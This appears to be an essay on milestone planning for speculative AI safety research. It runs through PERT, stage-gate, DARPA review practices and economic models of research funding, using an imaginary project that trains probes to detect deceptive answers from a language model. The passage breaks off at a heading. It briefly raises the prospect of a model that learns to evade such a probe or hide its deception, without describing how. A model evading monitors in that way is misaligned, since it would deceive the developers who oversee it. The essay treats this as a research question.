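# Milestone planning for speculative AI research

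## What a milestone plan is and where the method comes from

Milestone planning means describing in advance the states a project should reach on the way to its goal, usually with dates, and checking the work against them as it proceeds. Builders, weapons engineers and software companies have planned this way for decades, and research funders often ask applicants for a similar timetable. The practice is harder to justify when nobody knows whether the goal is reachable or how to reach it. This is the case for much AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm or acting against their developers' intentions.

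### One project, two plans

Take an imaginary team of four researchers with money for two years. They want to find out whether a language model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and giving an answer, reveals when the model is deceiving its user. Their main instrument is a probe, a small classifier that they train on those numbers to separate honest answers from deceptive ones. They could plan the same two years in either of these ways:

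| End of month | The project as deliverables | The project as questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Survey of earlier work | Can we produce answers that are deceptive, as opposed to merely wrong, and prove the difference? |
| 8 | Dataset of 10,000 labelled answers | Does a probe catch deceptive answers that a careful reader of the text misses? |
| 14 | Working probe, with code | Does the probe also work on kinds of deception absent from its training data? |
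| 20 | Software tool for outside users | Does it still work on a model that has learned to evade it? |
| 24 | Final report | What could a developer safely rely on it for? |

Every cell is a *milestone*, a state of the project that is described in advance and that somebody can check has been reached, usually with a target date. The deliverables are *output milestones*, which the team meets by producing something. A competent team with enough time can nearly always do that, and here it could do so even if the model's internal activity contained no trace of deception.

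A funder who finds this too lenient might also require the probe, by month 14, to catch 95 per cent of deceptive answers while flagging no more than 1 per cent of honest ones. That is a *result milestone*, which the team can miss despite flawless work if the signal the probe looks for isn't there. The questions in the right-hand column are *question milestones*, which the team meets by answering them, whatever the answer is.

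Suppose that in month 14 the probe turns out to be useless on unfamiliar kinds of deception. The project is on schedule if judged by its deliverables, since the dataset exists and the code runs. It has failed if judged by the funder's 95 per cent target, although it may just have made its most useful discovery. If its milestones are questions, it has met one with a "no", and the team now has to decide what to do with the remaining ten months. One weakness of question milestones is that a team can answer "partly" in any month. To make the question checkable, the researchers have to write down beforehand which kinds of deception they will test, on how many cases, and what scores will count as yes and as no.

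A *checkpoint* is a planned review at which someone may continue, change or stop the project. It need not fall on a milestone; a team can meet every quarter to discuss what it has learned. A *gate* is a checkpoint that the project must pass to continue. A *stopping rule* is a condition, written in advance, under which the team abandons a line of work, such as "if by month 8 no probe beats a careful reader, we drop probes." The team writes the rule early because by month 8 it will have a large dataset and a half-written paper about probes, and will look for reasons to continue.

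*Decomposition* means dividing a research goal into parts that people can work on and judge separately. The right-hand column breaks one large question into five smaller ones, and that breakdown is a guess about the subject. It assumes, for instance, that the deception researchers induce in month 3 resembles the deception that would matter in a deployed system. If it doesn't, the team can answer its early questions correctly and be no closer to answering the last one.

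Milestone planning also uses a few other terms. *De-risking* is small-scale early work to find out whether a step is feasible before anyone carries it out in full, such as spending two weeks on 200 answers before building a dataset of 10,000. *Back-casting* means setting intermediate milestones by working backwards from a dated final goal. For example, a report in month 24 needs a probe by month 14, which needs data by month 8. A *research agenda* states the problems a group means to work on and why, and it may not include dates.

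### Risk and uncertainty

Since Frank Knight's work in 1921, economists have distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. For planning, it is useful to say that a project carries *risk* when its owners know the steps but not how long each will take, and *uncertainty* when they don't know what the steps are.

Software written to a known specification mostly carries risk. A firm that commissions a payroll system knows it needs a database, tax tables, entry forms and tests. The work may take nine months or fifteen, and the client may change its mind, but nobody doubts that the system can be built. Building the dataset in the deception project is similar. The step from familiar to unfamiliar kinds of deception is different because it may be impossible, and because the sensible next step depends on how it turns out.

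Military planners faced the problem early in the Cold War. RAND's *Application of operations research to development decisions* distinguishes allocating a development budget efficiently from running an existing operation efficiently, and argues that allocating the budget is not essentially a choice among specific end products. However, the planning tools that later generations adopted came largely from people who had a specific end product and a deadline.

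### PERT and the Polaris missile

The best known of those tools is PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. It came out of Polaris, the US Navy's programme to develop a ballistic missile that a submerged submarine could launch. A Special Projects Office ran the programme from 1955 to 1960, according to Pryce (2011) in *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List*. In January 1958, a team drawn from that office, the consultancy Booz, Allen & Hamilton, and the contractor Lockheed began looking for a better way to track progress.

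Their first account, the U.S. Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958), begins by explaining why research is hard to schedule. Research involves intellectual as well as physical activity, has few precedents to base estimates on, and produces unpredictable results that force frequent changes of plan. The team still thought a project of this size needed something better than an occasional "how goes it".

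They also found fault with the milestones already on the Navy's charts. Many used words such as "evaluate", "test" or "determination", which left room to disagree about when the work was finished. The office and its contractors could interpret "successful test" differently. Summaries rated whole subsystems as in "good shape" or having a "minor weakness", so a small delay could go unnoticed until it held up something large. The remedy was to define each milestone as an event that everyone would recognise as happening at a specific point in time. A question milestone with no agreed standard for an answer would not meet that requirement.

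In PERT, planners draw the project as a network, with circles for events and arrows for the activities that lead from one event to the next. *Data Processing for PERT* (1960), a training manual from the U.S. Navy Special Projects Office, has them start from the final objective and work backwards to the present, which is the original engineering form of back-casting. Engineers give three estimates for each activity: an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b*. The expected time is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, and the variance, which measures how much the actual time may differ from it, is ((*b* − *a*)/6)². If the deception team thought its dataset would most likely take 6 weeks, but possibly 4 or 14, the expected time would be 7 weeks, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 weeks.

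An event where several paths meet can't happen until the longest path is finished. In the 1958 report's worked example, event 51 has to wait for both event 52 and event 53. The route through 52 takes 47 + 11 = 58 weeks on average and the route through 53 takes 70 + 15 = 85, so planners should expect event 51 in week 85. The final event follows seven weeks later, in week 92, but it was scheduled for week 82. The variances along the longest path add up to 38, which gives a standard deviation of about six weeks and a 5 per cent chance of finishing on time. The longest path is called the *critical path*. Activities that aren't on it have slack, meaning that they can slip somewhat without delaying the final event.

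A manager who receives this information about risk can move people or money to the critical path. But the network consists of events that must all occur, so it cannot show an alternative to follow if a step fails. The training manual also told estimators to leave unlikely technical breakthroughs out of their ranges. Planners did expect the network to change. Contractors reported every two weeks and could redraw it, and trainees practised replacing one activity with another. However, the 5 per cent figure made no allowance for redrawing. An engineer also cannot honestly give a value of *b* for a step that may be impossible.

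*Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues, 1959) presented PERT to a wider public. The Polaris missile programme succeeded, and its managers publicised PERT along with the missile. The method spread fast, and Laufer and Russell (2014) cite a count of nearly 1,000 books and articles on it by 1964.

Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist, later investigated how much PERT had steered the Polaris programme. Contractor executives told him that they had never used the data from the original PERT system and assumed that the Navy's technical officers had. The technical officers thought that the programme evaluators had used the data, and the evaluators said it was the Navy's representatives at the plants. Laufer and Russell quote the plant representatives' reply: "No, it must have been someone else." Sapolsky concluded that PERT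 had nothing directly to do with the technical success of Polaris, and that formal resistance to it faded once technical managers realised that their admiral wanted the appearance of adoption.

Interviews after the event are weak evidence, because engineers may forget that a chart shaped their meetings or be too proud to credit it. Still, it would be odd for every group to misremember in the same direction. One speaker in PMI's *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management* also visited the Polaris office early on to see whether the Air Force could use PERT, and recalls somebody there explaining that it was not all that helpful to project management.

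The Navy's team wrote in 1958 that the value of an evaluation process lies in the action it leads to. By that standard, PERT seems to have done little inside the Polaris programme, but it was quite useful in dealing with outsiders. *The Polaris System Development* (Sapolsky, 1972) describes PERT as largely a way to protect the programme from external interference, and Polaris won its battles for money and priority. A research group with a nervous funder might reasonably want the same protection from a milestone chart, but getting it wouldn't be evidence that the milestones improved the research.

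### Waterfall, stage-gate and Scrum

Software developers of the 1960s and 1970s arranged their work in a similar sequence of requirements, design, coding, testing and operation, finishing each phase before starting the next. This is called *waterfall* planning, and its milestones are mostly outputs, such as a signed specification or a finished design document. In the 1970 paper usually cited as its source, the engineer Winston Royce warned that testing comes so late in the simple version that a design fault may send the developers back to the start. That risk is tolerable when the product is well understood. In the deception project, however, researchers following a waterfall plan wouldn't discover until month 20 that the probe doesn't generalise.

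*Stage-gate* planning deals with that danger by allowing managers to cancel projects. Robert Cooper, a Canadian scholar of product development, developed it in the 1980s from studies of why some new industrial products succeed and others fail. Stages of work alternate with gates, where senior managers judge the team's work against criteria set earlier and decide whether to continue the project, cancel it, put it on hold or send it back for more work. The early stages are cheap and the later ones expensive, so a firm can afford to start many projects if it cancels most of them early. The method depends on the firm's willingness to do so, and on criteria that distinguish weak ideas from ones that are slow to show results.

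*Scrum*, which Ken Schwaber and Jeff Sutherland presented to other software developers in 1995, addresses the opposite worry, that a long plan will be wrong. A team works in *sprints*, fixed periods of a month or less. It picks tasks from a longer list at the start of each sprint, shows what it has finished at the end, and then reorders the list based on what it has learned. Scrum requires far less foresight than PERT or waterfall, but it assumes that the work comes in pieces that people can finish within a sprint. Research groups borrowing the method have had to confront that assumption.

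### Heilmeier's exams

The version of milestone planning that research funders know best comes from George Heilmeier, who directed the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) from 1975 to 1977. He said in an interview (DARPA, 2007) that some of his predecessors had stopped reading the orders that released money to projects. He read every order, commented on them, and worked out a standard set of questions with his staff.

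DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight questions about a proposed programme. What are you trying to do, without jargon? How do people do it today, and what limits them? What is new in your approach, and why should it work? Who cares? What are the risks? What will it cost? How long will it take? The last question is "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?" Cheney and Van Atta, in *DARPA’s Process for Creating New Programs*, explain that programme managers need answers to these questions before their superiors approve a programme. ARPA-H (2024), a sister agency for health, uses the same eight and adds two more.

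An exam in this sense is usually a result milestone with a date, agreed before funding starts. Heilmeier's own version of the questions in the interview also included whether the applicant had a risk reduction plan. DARPA often reduces a programme's risk with "seedlings", small projects that test a key concept before the main effort begins.

The agency's stealth aircraft went through a sequence of this kind. According to Cheney and Van Atta, DARPA paid for small preliminary studies, found by the summer of 1975 that only Lockheed and Northrop had credible concepts, and then backed Lockheed to build a quarter-scale aircraft. The Air Force doubted that such a plane was worth having. The project reached its milestone in 1977, when successful flights showed that it was possible to build and fly one, and William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief, responded by moving the project at once into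 a programme for operational aircraft. This is a favourable case, because engineers can measure radar visibility, and Cheney and Van Atta themselves caution that DARPA publicises its successes more than its failures.

It is less clear how often the questions stopped a project. When the interviewer asked how many projects survived them, Heilmeier said he didn't really remember, and that a better question would be how many had changed as a result of the discussions. He gave no figure for that either.

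### The two claims

People who recommend milestones for research may be making either of two claims. The first is that research can be divided in advance into steps whose completion means progress. If so, a team that has completed three of five steps is closer to its goal, and a missed date is a warning. The claim fails if teams regularly complete their steps without getting closer to their goals, or if the important work turns out not to be in the plan.

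Even researchers sympathetic to DARPA accept this claim only for some fields. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018) that the agency's model suits missions with quantifiable goals and sub-goals that managers can track. Their example is a programme at ARPA-E, the energy department's counterpart of DARPA, which required every applicant for storage research to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. They contrast it with the BRAIN Initiative, a federal programme to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, because nobody has a practical measure of that understanding. The deception project shares features with both. The probe's error rate is as measurable as the cost of a battery, but judging how well a low error rate on known cases predicts the rate on unknown ones is a matter of understanding, as in the BRAIN Initiative.

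The other, weaker claim is that periodic checkpoints improve research even where nobody can lay out the steps. This could be true even if the first claim is false. A review may make researchers write down what they have learned, let an outsider notice a dead end, or release people for something better. But reviews also take time to prepare and may push researchers towards questions with quick answers, and a binding review can end work on a good idea during its slow early years. Whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks is an empirical question, as is the prior question of whether reviewers ever stop or redirect anything.

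According to Azoulay and colleagues, DARPA focused on choosing the right people and giving them broad directions in the 1960s and 1990s, but emphasised milestones and go/no-go reviews under Heilmeier and again under Tony Tether, its director from 2001 to 2008, when missing a go/no-go milestone ended a project. Its AI programmes went through several of these changes. But the agency's mission and the politicians overseeing it changed over the same years, so comparing its strict and permissive periods can't isolate the effect of the reviews.

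## Mathematical models of research in steps

In a mathematical model, a theorist can change how a project is reviewed while holding everything else fixed, including the politics, which is impossible with a historical case like DARPA. The theorist must first specify the project's steps, with their costs and chances of success, and the results depend on these assumptions. The simplest models describe a researcher who plans alone and wants the project to succeed. Others add a funder who can't see what the researcher is doing, and a checkpoint that looks sensible in the first kind of model can backfire in the second.

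### Which step to do first

In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Jacob Steinhardt (2018) writes that as a machine learning researcher he used to do the easy parts of a project first, then hit an obstacle in the hard part that forced him to scrap the whole plan and most of the easy work. He proposes reducing uncertainty as fast as possible instead.

In the simplest model, every step of a project must succeed. If one fails, the researcher drops the project and saves the time the remaining steps would have taken. In Steinhardt's example, an easy step takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and a hard step takes four hours and succeeds 40 per cent of the time.

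Suppose first that the researcher finds out only at the end of a step whether it worked. Starting with the easy step takes 30 minutes, plus 240 more with probability 0.9, which is 246 minutes on average. Starting with the hard step takes 240 minutes, plus 30 more with probability 0.4, which is 252 on average. The easy step should therefore come first, though this saves only six minutes on average. The order would reverse if the hard step took 120 minutes, or if the easy step succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

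The general rule is to do the steps in descending order of (1 − *p*)/*t*, where *p* is a step's chance of success and *t* is the time it takes in minutes. This ratio, the chance of failure per minute of work, is 0.1/30 = 0.0033 for the easy step and 0.6/240 = 0.0025 for the hard one.

Steinhardt compares the orders by the time each can expect to save, and warns that this soon becomes intractable because *K* steps have *K*! possible orders. Ten steps have more than 3.6 million. But the ranking makes the comparison unnecessary, and the proof is short. Take any order and look at two neighbouring steps in it, one with chance *p* and time *t*, the other with chance *q* and time *u*. Swapping them doesn't affect the work that comes before them. It doesn't affect the work after them either, because the researcher gets that far only if both succeed. The time spent on the pair itself is

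- *t* + *pu* if the first step stays first, and
- *u* + *qt* if the two change places.

The first total is smaller when *t*(1 − *q*) < *u*(1 − *p*), which is the same as (1 − *p*)/*t* > (1 − *q*)/*u*. Any order that doesn't follow the ranking contains at least one pair of neighbours the wrong way round, and swapping them saves time. The researcher can repeat this until no such pair remains, so the ranked order must be the quickest.

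Factory inspectors had the same problem decades earlier. According to Grieshop's *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model* (1972), Price asked in 1959 how inspectors should order their tests if they reject an item at its first failure, and concluded that they had to evaluate every sequence. Mitten then proved in 1960 that they could divide each test's cost by its probability of rejecting the item and run the tests in order from the smallest result to the largest. Steinhardt's first rule uses the inverse of this ratio.

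His second rule is for failures that can come to light at any moment. If the chance of hitting an obstacle in the next minute stays the same throughout a step, the step's failure rate is −ln(*p*)/*t*, and the step with the highest rate should come first. The easy step's rate is 0.00351 per minute and the hard step's is 0.00382, so the hard one now goes first. The order changes because someone attempting the hard step will often discover the obstacle long before the four hours are up, and will spend 157 minutes on it on average. Starting with the hard step saves only a little over a minute for the whole project.

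The two rules are the same, since both divide a step's chance of failure by the time the researcher can expect to spend on it, which is the full *t* in the first case and less than *t* in the second. According to Grieshop, Miller extended Mitten's proof along these lines for army recruits who could retake a test several times.

Order matters more when the steps differ more. Steinhardt also compares a 12-hour step that has a 90 per cent chance of success with a two-hour step that has a 65 per cent chance. If a failure becomes apparent only at the end of a step, doing the short step first cuts the expected time from 13.8 hours to 9.8. He believes that sorting steps by failure rate should improve efficiency by a factor of two or three, which is more than either example yields. He reports that, after more than a year of little progress, he adopted his whole approach and then finished a project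 every four months, though he says other changes contributed.

Steinhardt acknowledges that the probabilities are guesses. A more serious difficulty is that researchers can't always choose the order of the steps. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, by Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, states the classical rule for tests that can be run in any order, but the imaginary team studying deception needs data before it can train a probe. Steinhardt works around this by de-risking, such as checking a few thousand examples before building the full dataset. In the formula, this check is a new step that takes far less time than the full one and exposes many of the same failures, so it ranks near the top.

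A team that follows this advice will have little to show at its first review. By month 3 it may have tested four doubtful steps on small samples and built nothing. Measured by output milestones, it would be behind a team that had spent the same months on a literature survey and a third of a dataset, even if the first team had already found out that the project couldn't work.

### Steps that depend on each other

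The ranking also assumes that the steps are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of another. Lazorick and Minder, in *A Least Cost Searching Sequence*, show how easily a planner can make this assumption without noticing. In 1964 they wanted to speed up book ordering at Pennsylvania State University, where staff looked up each title in up to five catalogues. The catalogues were alternative steps, and the first success ended the search. The same proof works with success in place of failure, so the best catalogue to try first is the one with the highest chance of success per minute. This rule meant they didn't have to compare all 120 possible sequences, and they estimated that the library could do 27 per cent more searches a year.

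They also put the chance that all five catalogues would lack a title at 3 per cent, the product of the five separate failure rates. That figure is right only if the catalogues' omissions are independent. A pamphlet from an obscure society is probably missing from several of them, so each failed search should lower the searcher's estimate of the next one's chance of success. Research approaches can also fail together. Steinhardt once spent months trying different approaches to a problem before he realised that they were all failing for the same reason, though he'd had the data to see it within a couple of weeks.

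Dependence also affects how much work a project takes. Steinhardt imagines a project with three steps and ten ways of doing each. Suppose only one way works in each step. If the researcher can test each step separately, finding all three takes at most 30 trials. If nothing works until all three choices are right, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, and the researcher will try about 500 on average to find the right one.

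In the deception project, the three choices might be how to induce the model to deceive, which part of its internal activity to read, and how to train the probe. A manager could make these the milestones for months 4, 8 and 12. But if the probe's accuracy is the only evidence on any of them, the team can't know in month 4 whether it chose well. It can only record that it made a choice, which is an output milestone, and a poor result in month 12 won't show which choice was wrong.

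Many real cases lie in between. Steinhardt mentions mathematical proofs in which the quality of the bound from step one determines how hard step two is. Any pass mark for step one is then arbitrary until someone knows what step two requires.

He suggests two ways to reduce the search. One is to ask why an attempt failed and look for reasons that would rule out a whole approach. In the example with 1,000 combinations, a single failed trial tests only 0.1 per cent of them, so it would be rash to conclude that probes don't work. The other is to cheat on a difficult component by using a mock version. The deception team could give developers a mock tool that reads the true labels from the answer sheet, and see what they do with it. If developers can't use even a perfect detector, the team needn't build a real one. If they can, the team has learned something about its last question in the first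 few weeks, before answering the other four.

Cheating of this kind lets researchers test dependent steps separately, but it isn't always possible. Nobody has an answer sheet for a model that has learned to hide its deception in ways the researchers haven't thought of. Researchers may therefore have to find out during a project whether it divides into steps, and a funder who asks for the division in the application is asking when the researchers know least about it.

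### What a gate is worth

A checkpoint can save money even when the researcher has the steps in the right order, because it gives the owners a chance to stop. For example, suppose a project has two stages that cost $1 million each, a 10 per cent chance of success, and a payoff of $20 million if it succeeds. Without a checkpoint, the owners' expected profit is 0.1 × $20 million − $2 million = 0, so they have no financial reason to start.

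If they review the project after the first stage, and the review identifies good and bad projects perfectly, they always pay for stage one and pay for stage two only when the project will succeed. The expected value is −1 + 0.1 × (20 − 1) = 0.9. Real reviews fail some projects that would have succeeded and pass some that won't. If the review passes a fraction *g* of the good projects and *b* of the bad ones, the expected value of a binding gate is −1 + 1.9*g* − 0.9*b*.

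| Review after stage one | Good projects it fails | Bad projects it passes | Value if binding | Value if owners can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fair | 30% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Poor | 50% | 20% | −0.23 | 0 |

Both imperfect reviews stop four out of five bad projects, but they differ in how many good projects they stop. Stopping a bad project saves 1, while stopping a good one forfeits 19. With *b* at 20 per cent, the gate has no value once it stops about 38 per cent of the good projects.

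The last column assumes that the owners know how accurate the review is and are free to ignore its result. Stage two costs 1 and success pays 20, so after a failed review they should continue if the project's chance of success is still above 5 per cent. A project that fails the fair review has a 4 per cent chance, so the owners stop. One that fails the poor review has a 6.5 per cent chance, so they continue, as they would have without a review, and lose only the time it took. A poor review can therefore do this kind of harm only if its result is binding.

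The case for binding project owners to a gate's result is the same as the case for stopping rules, because owners who have spent a year on a project may dismiss any review as a poor one. Whether to bind them depends on whether the judgement written into the gate beforehand is worse than the one the owners would make on the day. For research nobody has done before, the gate's author has few past projects from which to estimate how often either judgement is wrong.

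Holding the review early, before much money is spent, also helps. If stage one costs 0.2 and stage two costs 1.8, the total cost is unchanged, but the poor review is now worth having. A binding gate with the same error rates yields about 0.39. Cooper's stage-gate method keeps its early stages cheap for this reason. However, a stage costing a tenth of the budget may not produce enough evidence to keep the error rates that low.

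### Paying for early failure

The calculation treats the error rates as fixed, like those of a medical test. But researchers know what the review will look for and can change what they do in response. Economists study this with *principal-agent* models, in which a principal (here, a funder) pays an agent (here, a researcher) whose actions the principal can't observe.

Manso (2011) asks in *Motivating Innovation* how to pay someone to try something new. His model has two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the researcher can shirk, use a conventional method with known odds, or try a new method with unknown odds. At first the new method is less likely to succeed than the conventional one, but a single success would make it look better than the conventional one. The funder sees the successes and failures but not which method the researcher used.

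Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose the conventional method succeeds half the time. The new method either succeeds 80 per cent of the time or never, with equal odds, so its chance of success in the first period is 40 per cent. A researcher who sticks to the conventional method can expect one success over the two periods. One who tries the new method, keeps it after a success and drops it after a failure can expect 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02 successes. Trying the new method is slightly better because the researcher can go back if it fails.

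Now suppose that the funder pays for each success and ends the grant if the first period fails. The researcher can expect 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 paid successes with the conventional method and 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72 with the new one. A sensible researcher now chooses the conventional method, and the funder may never learn that there was an alternative.

Manso works out the cheapest contract that makes exploration worthwhile for the researcher. The funder pays nothing for a success in the first period, because the conventional method is the surest way to get one. Instead, the funder pays a researcher who succeeds twice, or who fails and then succeeds. If the new method is especially likely to fail at first, the funder may also pay for early failure, because failure is then good evidence that the researcher tried the new method. Under such a contract, a researcher who fails twice earns more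 than one who succeeds and then fails. But researchers who do nothing also fail, so the funder must also offer a larger reward for lasting success.

The scheme works only if the funder commits to both periods at the start. Manso shows that a series of one-period contracts costs more and, if the new method takes enough effort compared with the old one, cannot induce the researcher to try it. A grant renewed each year based on that year's results is structured much like such a series.

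This argument against gates does not hold in every case, because Manso finds that the threat of termination discourages idleness as well as exploration. Which effect matters more depends on how much effort the two methods take. A funder has a reason to threaten termination if it suspects that researchers will do nothing, but the threat makes things worse if the concern is that they will play safe. Manso also finds that exploration requires timely feedback, since researchers need to know how the new method did before deciding whether to keep it. His model therefore supports frequent reviews that inform the researcher, but gives much less support to paying researchers for first-period results.

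The laboratory experiment in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* supports the main result, but the contract is harder to apply to open-ended research. The payments depend on how likely the new method is to work and how much effort it takes, so the funder can't calculate them if nobody has thought of the method yet. Both sides must also agree on what counts as a success in each period. Even so, researchers who will lose their grant at the first failure have a reason to choose familiar work.

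### Asking researchers how far they have got

In Manso's model the funder can see whether each period was a success, but often only the researcher knows whether the work has made progress. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study a project that needs two breakthroughs in sequence. The funder sees the second, which completes the project, but must rely on the researcher to report the first. The researcher can divert the money to private ends, such as an unauthorised pet project, and no breakthrough can occur during that time. The model assumes both parties know that honest work will eventually succeed.

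Green and Taylor begin with a project that needs only one breakthrough. If the researcher were completely trustworthy, the funder should never stop paying, since success is only a matter of time. A deadline is useful only because the researcher might otherwise live on the grant for ever. The best deadline is

*T* = (1/λ) ln((λΠ − *c*)/φ),

where λ is the rate at which honest work produces breakthroughs, Π the value of success, *c* the cost of a year's work, and φ what the researcher gains by diverting a year's money. Suppose that a breakthrough takes two years on average (λ = 0.5), success is worth 6, a year costs 1, and diverting a year's money is worth 0.5 to the researcher. The deadline is then about 2.8 years, and there is a 25 per cent chance that the funder will cancel a project that would have succeeded. That is the price of keeping the researcher honest. As φ falls towards zero, the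 deadline moves off to infinity.

A single deadline works badly when a project needs two breakthroughs. A researcher who hasn't made the first one shortly before the deadline has almost no chance of making both, so they give up and divert the money. If breakthroughs come at the same rate as before, the chance of two in the last ten weeks is about 0.4 per cent, and in the last five weeks about 0.1 per cent. Halving the time cuts the chance to a quarter but only halves what the researcher can gain by diverting the money, so at some point giving up becomes the better option.

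The obvious remedy is a gate that ends the project if the researcher hasn't made the first breakthrough by a certain date. But the funder can't see the breakthrough, so everybody will claim to have made it. Green and Taylor find that the best contract uses a *soft deadline*, followed by one of two arrangements. With dates made up for illustration, it goes like this:

- Until month 24 the funder guarantees the money and asks for no reports. A researcher who finishes the whole project in this period receives a reward, which is larger the sooner it happens.
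- In month 24 the funder asks whether the researcher has made the first breakthrough. If the answer is yes, the researcher has 12 months to finish, and the funder cancels the project if that doesn't happen.
- If the answer is no, the project goes on probation. The funder may cancel it at any moment, at a constant rate that gives it 12 more months on average. If the researcher reports the breakthrough during probation, the 12-month clock starts then.

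This gives researchers no reason to lie. Someone without a breakthrough gets 12 months of money to divert by claiming one, and the same amount on average by admitting the truth. Researchers who do have the breakthrough prefer a certain 12 months to a probation that could end at any time. Green and Taylor know of no funder that announces such a lottery, but they note that agencies such as the US National Institutes of Health are vague about what happens when a progress report is very late, which may have a similar effect.

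Some of their other results also apply to milestone design. A funder gains by making reports slightly troublesome, because anyone who wants to lie in month 24 must do the paperwork, while a researcher who finishes early never does. If reports are too troublesome, the funder does better with informal ones. The funder also gains if the first stage takes somewhat longer than the second, but not if it takes nearly all the time. It is also better if only the researcher knows that the first stage is complete than if nobody knows, even though the funder must pay to get an honest answer.

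That last result supports dividing research into steps, provided that the steps are real. But the model's assumptions are far from speculative research, where the project might be impossible and each month without a breakthrough makes success look less likely. Suppose the project in the one-breakthrough example has only an even chance of being possible. After two years of honest work without a breakthrough, that chance has fallen to 27 per cent. Even an owner who fully trusts the researcher should stop after about 17 months, when the chance falls below one in three and another month's work costs more than it is likely to bring in. Green and Taylor deliberately excluded this kind of learning to isolate the effect of progress reports on incentives. They note that in earlier models with learning, funders who distrust their researchers often stop sooner than would be best for everyone.

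In these models, progress is also permanent. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues allow for setbacks, and find that after a late setback the sponsor should decide at random between cancelling the project and extending it. A project can therefore run far beyond its schedule and still be cancelled.

If the stages are unknown, the question in month 24 is meaningless. In Green and Taylor's model, a false claim of progress is always a lie. But the deception team might report in good faith that its probe detects deception, then discover a year later that the probe had detected something else, such as unusual wording. A contract that rewards honesty can't prevent that mistake. A reviewer who examined the evidence might catch it, but the model doesn't include one.

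### Dressing up results

In *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, Cornelli and Yosha (2003) study an entrepreneur funded in stages by a venture capitalist, who can abandon the project between stages. The venture capitalist judges the project's progress by a signal that the entrepreneur can improve without improving the project, which Cornelli and Yosha call window dressing. The entrepreneur has an incentive to do this because a good signal makes the venture capitalist less likely to pull out. In an earlier version, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt*, Cornelli and Yosha (1997) found that under an ordinary mixture of debt and shares the entrepreneur will always manipulate the signal.

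The fair gate in the table passed 70 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones, and was worth 0.15. Suppose that teams with bad projects learn to make their results look better than they are and now pass 60 per cent of the time, while teams with good projects don't bother. The value of the gate falls to −0.21, which is worse than having no gate. If teams with good projects start doing the same, they will pass more often and the loss will shrink. Once everyone passes, the funder is in the same position as without a gate, except that the teams have spent months making their results look better.

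Researchers can do this without faking anything. The funder in the previous section wanted a probe that caught 95 per cent of deceptive answers by month 14. A team at 80 per cent could drop the ambiguous cases from its test set, or spend three months tuning the probe to the kinds of deception the funder will test. Either approach would help the team pass the gate without making the probe work on a new kind of deception.

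Cornelli and Yosha's remedy is a convertible security, which the investor can exchange for a large share of the company. Exaggerating then becomes risky for the entrepreneur, because an impressed investor may convert and take that share. If the terms are right, the entrepreneur prefers not to manipulate the signal.

Few safety projects have any equity to convert, but a funder could apply the same principle by making impressive results trigger a consequence that only a team with real results would welcome. For example, a probe that passed the 95 per cent mark might go straight to an outside group to use on its own models. A team that had inflated its score would then be exposed sooner. This idea extrapolates from Cornelli and Yosha's proof, which concerns ownership rather than reputation.

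The model also requires a signal that the funder and the team have identified in advance. When the steps are unknown, there may be no such signal, and the funder will have to judge a narrative instead. This makes it harder for the team to aim at a particular number but easier to tell a good story. Question milestones reduce the temptation to do either, but they don't remove it if the team suspects that a "no" will end its funding anyway.

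### Steps that nobody lists in advance

All these models take the steps, or at least the methods, as given. In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider (2021) let the steps emerge from the research. They place possible questions along a line. Neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers, so researchers who answer one also learn something about the others nearby. Their uncertainty about a question grows with its distance from the questions they have answered. If researchers know only the answer at point 0, the variance of their guess about point 4 is 4. If they also know the answer at point 8, they can interpolate, and the variance falls to 4 × 4/8 = 2.

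In Carnehl and Schneider's model, a researcher picks a question and decides how much effort to put into answering it. Questions further from existing knowledge are harder to answer, and the search can fail. Researchers left to themselves choose questions that are too close to existing knowledge, and they fail too often. They tend to advance one step beyond the last discovery.

A funder can sometimes do better by encouraging a *moonshot*, a discovery so far from existing knowledge that it has little immediate use. Its value comes later, when other researchers work from both the discovery and existing knowledge to fill in the gap between them. This is worthwhile if society is patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive.

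Back-casting also starts from a distant point, but planners choose the intermediate steps before anyone has reached that point. In Carnehl and Schneider's model, researchers choose the intermediate questions after the distant discovery, or moonshot, and partly because of it. If they had listed the questions at the start, they would have chosen different ones. Reviewers who checked only whether each discovery built on the last would have counted the moonshot as a detour.

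Even in this mathematical model, the most open-ended of them, the researchers know how far apart any two questions are, so they can work out how uncertain each answer is and how hard it will be to find. The deception team, by contrast, can't measure how far an AI model that has learned to evade its probe is from the models it has already tested. Until it can, it can't tell whether the question it has scheduled for month 20 is a small step from its earlier work or a very large one.

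## Controlled experiments on planning and exploration

Theorists assume that researchers respond to a contract by working out what pays best. Experimenters can check this by randomly assigning people different contracts and watching what they do. They can also check two assumptions behind most milestone plans: that people can tell in advance how long a step will take, and that measuring progress towards a goal helps them reach it. But most of these experiments last between an hour and a few weeks, and the experimenter usually knows the right answer, so how far the results apply to research depends on how closely each task resembles it.

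### The lemonade stand

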